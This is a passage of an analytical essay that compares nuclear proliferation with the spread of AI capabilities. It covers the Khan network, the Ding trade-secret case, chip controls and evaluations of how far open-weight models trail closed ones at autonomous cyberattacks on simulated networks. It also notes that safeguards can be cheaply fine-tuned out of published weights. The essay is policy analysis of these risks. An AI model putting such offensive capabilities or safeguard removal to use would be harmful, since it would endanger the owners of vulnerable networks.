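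However, Libya had started those talks in March 2003, seven months before the seizure, and had wanted an end to its isolation for much longer. The United Nations had suspended its sanctions in 1999, after Libya handed over two suspects in the bombing of an American airliner over Scotland, but American sanctions were still in place. Some American officials gave more credit to the invasion of Iraq, which began just after Libya's first approach, but that approach could also have been the next step in a negotiation already under way.

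Libya was still importing centrifuge parts during the talks. Gaddafi may have been keeping the programme as a bargaining chip, or may not have decided to give it up. Either way, the seizure made it harder for him to negotiate while hiding the enrichment work, so it probably affected how soon and how completely Libya disclosed its programme more than whether it was willing to make a deal. The programme had also enriched no uranium in more than twenty years of effort, so Gaddafi was giving up much less than a working route to a bomb.

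### What nobody could recall

Libya's equipment was easy to remove once Libya agreed to give it up. In early 2004 the United States took away the centrifuges, the uranium gas and other equipment by air and sea. Inspectors could count the machines and check the count against the network's shipping records. Officials had missed one container on the BBC China, and the Libyans reported it when it reached Libya in March 2004. Investigators could identify a missing shipment and often find it, because a centrifuge can be in only one place.

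Weapon documents were harder to contain. Libya handed over its set, and American officials took it away under the International Atomic Energy Agency's seal. But some pages were copies of copies, so at least one earlier version had existed elsewhere. Removing Libya's set did not remove that earlier version or any other copies the network had made. Investigators could not account for all the sets of blueprints the network had held.

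The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including material related to weapon design, was in electronic form. Khan's suppliers no longer needed to carry paper drawings between countries, and a seller could give a buyer copies of the files and still keep his own. Inspectors who found one copy could not tell how many others existed. Even a member of the network who truthfully said he had surrendered his files might not know whether someone else had kept copies.

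Swiss investigators seized one such collection from the family of Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer. Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco had supplied Khan's network, and Urs had worked at the Malaysian factory that made the parts on the BBC China. Urs later said he had told American intelligence about the shipment. In November 2007 the Swiss government ordered officials to destroy the family's files, which included weapon designs, and the decision became public the following year.

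The government said it wanted to keep the designs from falling into the wrong hands. Critics objected that it had destroyed evidence for a criminal case, including evidence about the family's work for the CIA. Both concerns were reasonable. If the files had been kept, their security would have depended on every prosecutor, court and archive that handled them. But destroying them made it harder to find out what the Tinners had received and who else might have it, and did nothing about any copies outside Swiss hands. Even within Switzerland, officials later found that federal prosecutors still had duplicates of some of the pages.

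## How older AI capabilities reach new holders

Anyone with a copy of a trained AI model can make another, just as Khan's suppliers could copy their weapon files. But in the best-documented cases of AI capabilities reaching new holders in 2026, developers published the models themselves, so the new holders did not need espionage, help from a state or a black market. A Google engineer stole AI secrets, but they were plans for the computers that train models, and a judge found too little evidence that he meant to help a foreign government.

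### The Google engineer who copied data-centre secrets

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account, according to the 2025 indictment as summarised in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The files described Google's AI chips, a networking component, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights.

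By about June 2022 Ding was discussing the job of chief technology officer at a young Chinese company. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. In a document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's platform and wrote "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting the company, an intern used Ding's Google badge to make him appear to be at the office.

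Ding's case is closer to Khan's than to Fuchs's, because Ding planned to use the documents himself in another country. On the tacit-knowledge view, such a theft is more serious, because the thief can supply some of the skill that the documents leave out. But Zhisuan's document was a sales pitch, and copying Google's platform would also have taken thousands of chips and many engineers. Reports of the case describe plans and meetings with investors, but no working supercomputer.

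In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. American officials called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to Telangana Today's *US jury convicts ex-Google employee of stealing AI secrets for China*. The US Department of Justice said the evidence showed he meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

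In August, seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions but upheld his trade-secret convictions, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. He ruled that the evidence did not show that, between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The dates may have mattered. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme and wrote that he wanted to help China build world-class computing infrastructure, but he applied in late 2023, months after the uploads ended.

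On 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, but the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that his company was one of them and that he is appealing his conviction.

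Ding has therefore been convicted of stealing AI trade secrets but, for now, not of espionage. His case is also not evidence of whether any government has stolen the weights of a leading model. Such a theft could stay hidden for a long time, because copying a file leaves the original in place. A government that discovered one might also keep quiet to protect its sources, as the US government did with Theodore Hall.

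### Chips, and access that the owner can withdraw

China could give Pakistan a bomb design because the Chinese government owned it. The leading American AI models belong to companies, and a government that wants to help an ally has more say over chips than over the models that run on them. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China and has approved large sales to companies in the Gulf. A country that receives chips still needs a model, which it can train or download.

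AI companies decide who may use their most capable models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave 13 large American firms, including Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase, access to Mythos Preview, a model it had announced as having strong hacking abilities, and barred Chinese firms. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian news report, reproduces a social-media post about a paper that tried to measure what the 13 gained. They disclosed about 120 percent more software flaws, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month, when compared with 267 Chinese technology firms, but only about 40 percent more when compared with 26 large firms outside China.

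This estimate has the same weakness as Kroenig's estimate of the value of nuclear help. Anthropic chose the firms, and it may have chosen ones that were about to find more flaws anyway. The large difference between the two comparisons suggests that the choice of firms affects the result. The estimate also includes only flaws that firms disclosed, so it would miss any they fixed quietly.

Anthropic gave these firms access to a model but kept the weights. It can therefore end their access, whereas China could not take back what Pakistan had learned from Chinese drawings.

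An illicit trader can sell AI chips or access to a closed model. American prosecutors have charged several people with smuggling restricted AI chips to China. Smuggled chips resemble Khan's centrifuges, since investigators can count them and a buyer needs engineers to use them. Someone who resells access to a closed model has less to offer than Khan did with his weapon documents, because the developer can close the account and the customer then keeps only the answers the model has already given. Those answers still have some value, because someone can train another model on them.

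### How far open-weight models trail

A person who downloads an open-weight model can keep using it without anyone's permission. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, argued that models running on private computers had made it impossible to detect misuse or check what a model was for. They were writing about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and gave no examples of people misusing a model in this way. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) makes the same point about monitoring, and adds that users can often remove a published model's training to refuse harmful requests.

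Pan and Cheng also thought that the Chinese company DeepSeek had disproved the assumption that only billion-dollar companies could train and run the best models. However, publishing a model makes it much cheaper for other people to run, but they would still have to pay for the computing to train a better one.

The value of an open-weight model to its new holders depends partly on how old its capabilities are. Researchers estimate this by finding when a closed model first matched the open model's test score. If a closed model reached that score in February and the open one came out in June, the lag is four months. Defenders with access to the closed model have about that long to fix the weaknesses it can exploit.

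AISI made its estimate in July 2026 with two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and cryptography, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded novice to those that usually require ten years of experience. Only eight tasks were in the hardest group. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released in February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind.

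The other kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model tries to break into by itself. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, and this result is the source of the upper end of AISI's estimate of four to seven months.

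V4-Pro did worse on that range than a closed model released seven months earlier, which was not among the best at cyber tasks even when it was new. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the best closed models on long attacks, so AISI's estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

AISI trusts its results from the ranges less than those from the short tasks because it has fewer ranges. It may also have slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. It warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities.

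Other groups have measured the lag differently. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026 on a general index of AI ability. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, timed human experts on hacking tasks and then tested which of those tasks AI models could do. It found that open models were 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. An earlier AISI report gave a general gap of four to eight months, based on outside data.

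| Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's earlier report | General ability | 4 to 8 months |
| The Decoder on Lyptus, April 2026 | Hacking tasks timed with human experts | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Epoch AI's index of cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

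All of these estimates are in months, but the groups disagree about whether the gap is growing. AISI had measured a cyber lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so its newer figure suggests they were catching up. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports a slightly larger gap in general ability than the three months Epoch AI had reported in October 2025. Barry's later cyber figure is also larger than most of AISI's range, but he used different tests, so it doesn't show that the cyber gap had widened again.

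Some of the difference may also come from when the lag is measured. Leading open models come out every few months, while closed models keep improving in between. If an open model is four months behind at release and nobody publishes a better one for three months, people who rely on open models will by then be using capabilities that are seven months old. The average lag over the whole period would therefore be higher than the lag measured on release days, even if nothing about the developers had changed.

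How much less an open model can do depends on both its lag in months and how fast closed models are improving. Lyptus measured ability by the length of task, in expert time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For the best models, this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If open models are L months behind and the length doubles every T months, they can handle tasks 2^(−L/T) times as long as the best closed models can. Here L and T are both 5.7, so open models can handle tasks half as long. The best closed models in the study could do three-hour tasks, which suggests about an hour and a half for the best open ones. If closed models started to improve faster and the lag stayed the same, open models would fall further behind in ability.

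New holders also pay less. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at a range cost about $85 with the two closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Someone who can afford only a few attempts with a closed model could make dozens with V4-Pro, though more attempts help only if V4-Pro has some chance of succeeding.

### How other developers catch up

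Users can get a capability from published weights, but a developer has to train the open model first. The developer can rediscover the methods or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

There is good evidence that leading companies can match one another through their own work. In April 2026, according to AISI, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever recorded. Neither company had time to learn much from the other's finished model, so they probably reached similar abilities separately. However, both could read the same research and hire from the same small group of experts.

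The same pattern appears in general ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October, Google's newest model had tied with one of Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index, just behind the models from Anthropic and OpenAI that shared first place. This supports the rediscovery view for a few rich companies that already had chips and experienced staff. It is much weaker evidence about newcomers without those resources, which may have to wait until the cost falls, as Pilz and colleagues argued.

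Distillation lets a developer skip some of this work by training on the answers that a closed model gives to its customers, without stealing the model's weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission. Outsiders have trouble checking such accusations. The accuser can see suspicious patterns in its customers' accounts, but only the accused developer knows what went into its training data. A high test score does not settle the matter either, because a developer could have earned it through distillation, original research or both. Even proof of distillation would not show how much it helped, just as knowing that Kurchatov read stolen papers does not show how much they helped him.

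The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is weak at exploiting software flaws. Closed models have safeguards that limit the help they give the public with hacking. A developer who distilled one could therefore collect many answers about ordinary programming but few about attacks, and the resulting model would be better at programming than at hacking. The lags in the table fit this explanation, since Epoch AI puts open models four months behind in general and six to seven months behind on cyber.

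The Decoder's explanation is a plausible guess, but the same pattern could appear without distillation. Moonshot may have spent less effort on hacking skills, or had less computing power for the long training they require. Epoch AI also made its general and cyber estimates five months apart.

### When an open model finished The Last Ones

Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April 2026. An open model completed it in July, earlier than the August to November range expected if open models are four to seven months behind.

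The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly after Moonshot released it on 16 July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the range in one of ten attempts. Moonshot had not yet published the weights but planned to by 27 July, and TechInformed confirms that it later published them. If Moonshot kept to that date, then three to four months after the first closed model finished the attack, anyone could download a model that had also done so.

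The rest of the assessment shows that Kimi K3 had still not caught up with the best closed models. One of the assessment's tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. The most serious result is full control, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
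|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that gave full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

The most capable closed models finished The Last Ones in six or seven out of ten attempts. Kimi K3 had repeated Mythos Preview's feat, but it was also well behind that model on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview scored about 57 percent according to the post that Mediafax reproduced.

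The forecast was a poor guide partly because it used a lag that AISI had estimated from models' average performance to predict the date of a first completion, which depends on a model's best attempt. A model that usually stops halfway can occasionally finish, so an open model may complete the attack months before its average performance matches that of Mythos Preview.

Luck also matters more for a first completion than for an average. If a model has an independent probability p of finishing each attempt, its chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^10. That chance is about 65 percent for a model that finishes 10 percent of the time, and 26 percent for one that finishes 3 percent of the time. A single success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. In another ten attempts, Kimi K3 might have finished several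 times or not at all.

AISI had also warned that the lag it measured between open and closed models could not be used to predict when open models would match Mythos Preview. It had compared GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro with closed models released up to February 2026, before the large jumps in April. Nobody could know whether open developers would repeat such a large advance in the usual few months or take much longer.

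Even the starting date is debatable. AISI's April report shows when it tested Mythos Preview, but Anthropic must have had the model for some time before that. Most people could not use Mythos Preview in April. The downloadable Kimi K3 may have been one of the first models available to them that had completed the attack, although four closed models on public release had also done so by July.

Completing The Last Ones is also easier than attacking a well-protected company. The evaluators gave Kimi K3 initial access to the network, which they had built with a route to the end. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A success rate of one in ten would be less useful on a real network, where failed attempts might alert the defenders. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone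 had directed it and given it access.

It is unclear from later tests whether or when an open model matched Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers published their findings on GLM-5.3 in September, within the forecast period. Counting back Barry's six to seven months from late October gives late March to late April, so GLM-5.3 could have been slightly behind Mythos Preview or about equal to it.

Vals, an American company, later found a smaller gap between open and closed models, according to Mediafax, citing WIRED. Across two simulated company networks, a DeepSeek model achieved 73 percent of the goals and a restricted OpenAI model about 81 percent. The gap was wider in the harder network, where the model had to break into one company to reach another. There the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 goals and the DeepSeek model met 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with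 the OpenAI model. Two networks are a small sample, and the results are not comparable with those from The Last Ones.

By December the best closed models were solving a harder test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security and no deliberate route in. With their safeguards off, two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while an older OpenAI model failed every time. AISI said it expected to test other laboratories' models later, so how far open models lag on this range is still unknown.

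## Where the nuclear comparison holds for AI and where it fails

Researchers disagree about whether the history of nuclear weapons helps in judging what happens as AI capabilities spread. Much of the debate concerns whether governments should copy nuclear treaties and inspections. How much a new holder gains from an older capability is a separate question, and the nuclear cases may help answer only one of these questions.

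### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that many of them use the comparison in ways that don't require the two technologies to be alike. Nuclear history gives researchers concepts such as deterrence, examples of failed policies, and precedents for ambitious proposals. One such failure was the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Researchers Hatz cites think Moscow rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and they warn that an AI agreement locking in one country's lead would look just as unfair to its rivals.

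Hatz included only works that set out to learn from nuclear history and examined a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. Her review therefore shows how researchers use the comparison, but not how often it misleads them.

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord drew on Soviet spying to estimate that even an AI developer with security as tight as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within roughly two months to two years of each breakthrough. A summary of Britain's MAUD report reached Moscow about two months after the committee finished it, while the news that plutonium could fuel a bomb took about two years. Ord concluded that developers can't leave safety research until a powerful system is nearly ready, because rivals would by then be just behind them.

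Ord admits that the Soviet Union may have been a special case, since no other country spied so successfully and many of its agents believed in communism. But he argues that a belief in openness could lead AI researchers to leak secrets too. A bigger problem is that a country can have its rival's ideas and still be years behind. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb until eight years after it received the MAUD summary. Ord's conclusion is therefore more convincing for AI companies that already have chips and experienced staff than for newcomers.

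Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, borrow more directly from nuclear policy. They want governments to control AI chips as they control enriched uranium, and developers to guard their model weights, because nobody can take back released weights. They consider it implausible that companies could keep out a superpower's spies, like those who passed the American bomb design to the Soviet Union. They aim instead to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and so to prevent transfers like the black-market sale of a bomb design to Libya.

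### Why critics reject the comparison

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) object that AI is a general-purpose technology with no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. They describe the nuclear export rules as a cartel, which works only if its members control something that everyone else needs. They also argue that AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves, whereas even the oldest kind of nuclear weapon transforms a country's position.

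Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that both technologies depend on scarce physical inputs, but think the differences matter more. AI models are digital, so they are easy to copy and hard to track. Private firms also lead AI development. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models built by firms in 2023 and two built by governments. They see a sharp line between civilian and military nuclear work, but the same AI system might help one person design a drug and another make a nerve agent.

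The line between peaceful and military nuclear work is not sharp. Robichaud points out in Asterisk that the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, so a country can comply with the treaty and still come "a screw's turn" from a weapon. But inspectors can at least measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, while no similar measurement of an AI model would show whether its owner means to design drugs or poisons.

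Private firms were also involved in nuclear proliferation, since the Khan network had suppliers in 13 countries. The important difference is that the owner of an AI model may have a commercial reason to publish it, which no government had for publishing a bomb design.

These are good reasons not to copy nuclear institutions wholesale. They give less reason to ignore the nuclear cases when judging who benefits from a leak, because a leak's value still depends on what else the receiver has.

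### Ideas, weights and chips

Like Fuchs's reports, stolen AI training methods can spare the receiver some research and false starts, but the receiver still has to train a model. Spies delivered about 10,000 typed pages on the American bomb, by one Soviet estimate that Ord cites, but the Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium.

The *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness* calls AI companies' key technical breakthroughs "the blueprints". It argues that companies need to secure these breakthroughs years before they need to secure model weights equally well, because the breakthroughs will matter more than a computer cluster 10 or 100 times larger. If that is right, stealing the ideas could help a rival more than obtaining a large shipment of chips. But if progress depends mainly on using more chips, a thief without them gains little, like a country that has a bomb design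 but no fissile material.

Someone who obtains the weights gets much more. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes Nevo and colleagues, who point out that weights are the product of the computing, prepared data and improved methods that went into training. They add that, in some cases, whoever acquires the weights can use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. In the earlier formula, stolen ideas shorten only D, the design time, but weights also cut M because they replace the training. Weights are therefore closer to what China gave Pakistan, which was a tested design and enough uranium for two bombs.

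Researchers disagree about what chips correspond to in the nuclear comparison. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares training a model to enriching uranium, with chips as the centrifuges, data centres as the enrichment plants and the trained model as the enriched uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues instead compare chips to the uranium. The centrifuge comparison fits training, when a developer uses chips to make a model as a country uses centrifuges to make bomb material. The uranium comparison fits later use, when someone who has downloaded the finished model needs chips only to run it, as the physical ingredient that the download does not include.

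Neither comparison accounts for copying. Pakistan could make only two bombs from the Chinese uranium, but someone with a model's weights can make as many copies as they have room to store. Weights serve the same role as bomb material, but they spread like the Khan network's electronic blueprints, which nobody could recall. Nothing in the nuclear cases had both properties, so those cases probably understate the value of leaked weights.

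The nuclear comparison may overstate the spread of AI capabilities in one respect. A recipient can't learn how to train a better model from the weights alone, so one without the training methods, data and chips may have to wait for the next release.

The knowledge that something is possible spreads more easily than ideas or model weights. Every government learned from Hiroshima that a bomb could work, and AI companies reveal the same kind of knowledge whenever they announce what a new model can do, even if they let hardly anyone use the model.

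An AI version of the Nth Country Experiment could measure how much each kind of leak helps. One team would get only published research, a second would also get a leading developer's private training methods, and a third would get the weights. All would have the same budget and try to reach the same score. The score could come from an ordinary programming test, so nobody would need to create a dangerous model. The money and time each team needed would show whether ideas or training were the main obstacle.

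### How far chips do the work of uranium

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists similarities between advanced chips and nuclear material. Both have civilian and military uses, both require a lot of capital, and officials can count them and watch the few companies that produce them. But chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at a border can't find them. Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced chips into China, and expect Chinese companies to catch up with today's suppliers eventually.

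*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends nuclear-style controls against the objection that AI is only software. It accepts the objection for a trained model but not for training, which takes very expensive equipment and a lot of electricity. It calculates that if past trends continued, the largest training runs of 2030 would use five gigawatts, as much as several large power stations produce. Governments could monitor such projects much as they monitor enrichment plants.

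This is a good answer for the newest models but not for trailing capabilities, because someone else has already done the training. The proposed rules also apply only above a threshold, currently about 10²⁶ calculations, which governments are meant to raise over time so that it covers only a few leading systems. As training becomes more efficient, a developer can reach last year's capability with less computing and may fall below the threshold. The developer would then avoid the extra scrutiny, even though the capability is no less harmful.

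*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency's accounting of nuclear material. It would check, among other things, the computing used in training and the developer's declared limits on where and how people may use the model. Inspectors might confirm how much computing was used at a data centre, but they could not make someone who had downloaded the weights respect those limits.

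A person with an open-weight model still needs chips to run it. A country with half the uranium needed for a bomb cannot build one, but someone with half as many chips can often run the same model more slowly or run fewer copies, provided the model still fits in memory. A shortage of chips therefore limits how much a holder can do at once more than whether they can use the capability at all. This supports Horowitz and Kahn's point that AI's value is a matter of degree.

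Holders can also rent chips. AISI estimated that a full attempt at a simulated attack with an open model would cost from about $1 to $46 at developers' advertised prices. Companies that rent out computing could check their customers, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a proposal to treat these companies somewhat like banks, which also sit between users and a regulated activity. Such checks would miss anyone who owned enough chips.

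Chips will limit holders less if a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper to run. If the cost of an attempt halves every h months, the same budget pays for 2^(t/h) times as many attempts after t months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cost halves every six months and a budget covers 10 attempts today. Two years later it covers 160, and a chip control that seriously limited the holder at first might hardly matter.

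Making bomb material also became cheaper. Ord notes that after the war, small teams got centrifuges to work that were far more efficient than the enrichment methods the Americans had used. But Khan's customers still had to build a plant, while someone who downloads an AI model does not.

Testers could measure how long chips remain a useful limit by repeating the same task every few months and recording the cheapest setup that completes it. They would also need records of how many chips real attacks used. If attackers had used only a few rented chips, hardware controls could do little about older models. But if the most damaging attacks had needed thousands of chips at once, those controls might still prevent the worst harm for years after a model's release.

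### Whether the new holder needs skill

Libya gained nothing from its bomb documents because its scientists never seriously studied them. A downloaded model runs as soon as someone loads it on suitable hardware, and it can do some of the work that documents describe but leave to people. In this respect it resembles the laboratory machines that replaced Dennis's unusually dexterous technician. A model can also answer questions, like the Chinese lecturers but unlike the papers from Fuchs.

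But running a model is only the start of causing harm. Kimi K3 completed its simulated attack after evaluators gave it access to an undefended network. A real attacker has to choose a target, get in, avoid notice and use the result. Someone without experience may also fail to recognise a bad answer, as the Libyans failed to realise that pages were missing.

The need for skill probably varies with the kind of harm. A model attacking software can often check immediately whether a step worked and try something else if it didn't. A person trying to make a physical weapon has to obtain materials and work with them by hand, and mistakes can be slow, expensive or dangerous to discover. The tacit-knowledge view should therefore hold better for physical weapons than for cyberattacks. Horowitz and Kahn wrote in June 2025 that it was still uncertain whether AI gives unskilled people dangerous knowledge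 about weapons of mass destruction. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that uncertainty is no longer very reassuring.

One person's skill can also serve many users. Klyman and Piliero point out that removing a model's safeguards through further training is easy and inexpensive. Even if it were hard, only one person would have to do it and publish the altered weights. Every country that built a bomb needed its own machinists and engineers, because nobody could copy a trained workforce. But programmers can package some of the skill needed for an attack in software and share it, which removes much of the delay that the tacit-knowledge view predicts.

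An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point gives a reason to expect slower effects. Technologies with many uses, such as electricity, took years or decades to spread through an economy, and a country's ability to absorb them often mattered more than its ability to invent them. This applies to an army that has to retrain and reorganise, but a small criminal group that wants one working attack has much less to reorganise and avoids most of the management problems that Hymans blames for slow bomb programmes.

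A controlled trial could test how much skill still matters. Researchers would randomly assign novices and professionals to use either a downloaded model or only ordinary reference material, then ask them all to complete an entire attack in a closed test network. If novices with the model did nearly as well as professionals, lack of skill would no longer offer much protection. If the model mainly helped the professionals, it would be more like a good set of workshop notes. Either result would hold only for the models tested, so researchers would have to repeat the trial as new ones appeared.

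### Years for the bomb, months for AI

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) calls the speed of diffusion the key difference between AI and nuclear technology. The dates seem to support this. The Soviet Union tested its copy of the American bomb four years after the original. China tested a warhead in 1966 and gave the design to Pakistan in the early 1980s, and the Khan network sold weapon documents to Libya in about 2001. By contrast, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four to seven months on most estimates.

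These figures measure different things. Most of the 35 years between China's test and Libya's purchase passed before anyone with the design wanted to hand it over. Drawings are easy to copy and carry, so the delay does not show that designs travel slowly. The gaps between countries' first tests do not show this either, because they include years when a country was not yet trying to build a bomb. The table combines Ord's first-test dates with MacKenzie's approximate dates for when each country began work.

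| Country | Years from the first American test to its own | Years before it began work | Years from starting work to its test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Britain | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| France | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| China | 19 | About 10 | About 9 |

France tested its bomb 15 years after the United States but took only about five years once it started. AI developers don't leave such pauses, because several of them are always trying to match the leader, and some plan to publish the result. The last column is therefore a fairer comparison with AI than the first. It still shows years instead of months, so AI capabilities do spread faster, though not by as much as the 35-year figure suggests.

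Even the last column isn't quite comparable with the AI lags, because it counts from the start of a country's programme, whereas open-model developers had years of experience before they matched any particular closed model. The hydrogen bomb may be a better parallel. By the early 1950s, experienced weapon laboratories in both the United States and the Soviet Union were working on one. Ord lists an American test in 1952 and a Soviet one in 1953, though he notes that the first "true" Soviet hydrogen bomb came in 1955. The gap between the two established programmes was therefore one to three years, which is much closer to the AI lags than the gaps between first atomic tests are.

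The end points differ too. A nuclear interval ends when a country explodes a bomb, which others can often detect. According to the Modern War Institute, weather aircraft with special filters picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet test. An AI lag ends when a published model reaches a certain score, but a developer may have had an equally capable model in private for months. A high score also doesn't show that anyone has used the model to do harm.

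Governments' decisions also slowed the bomb's spread, if Robichaud is right that most of those able to build it chose not to. That restraint worked because only governments could run a programme, and only a few dozen capable ones had to be persuaded. But anyone with the right hardware can use an open-weight model. If, to invent a figure, one in 100,000 people who download a model wants to cause serious harm, a million downloads would give it to ten such people, and a norm that most users respect would not stop them.

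Unlike an old bomb design, an old AI capability may also lose value. The 1966 warhead would have been just as destructive in 2001. A model that could break into many networks in April may be able to break into fewer by December, if defenders have spent those months fixing the flaws it exploits. Organisations that have fixed nothing remain just as exposed to the old model, even if much better ones now exist. For them, Horowitz and Kahn's point that AI's value is continuous makes little difference, because the old model is already good enough to break in.

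A proper comparison of speed would require three dates for the same capability: when a developer first had it, when anyone could download it, and when someone first used a downloaded model to do serious damage. It would also require an estimate of how many targets were still vulnerable by then. Testers can already give rough estimates of the first two dates for some cyber tasks. The date of first damage is harder to establish, because an attacker who runs a model on private computers leaves no account records with its developer.
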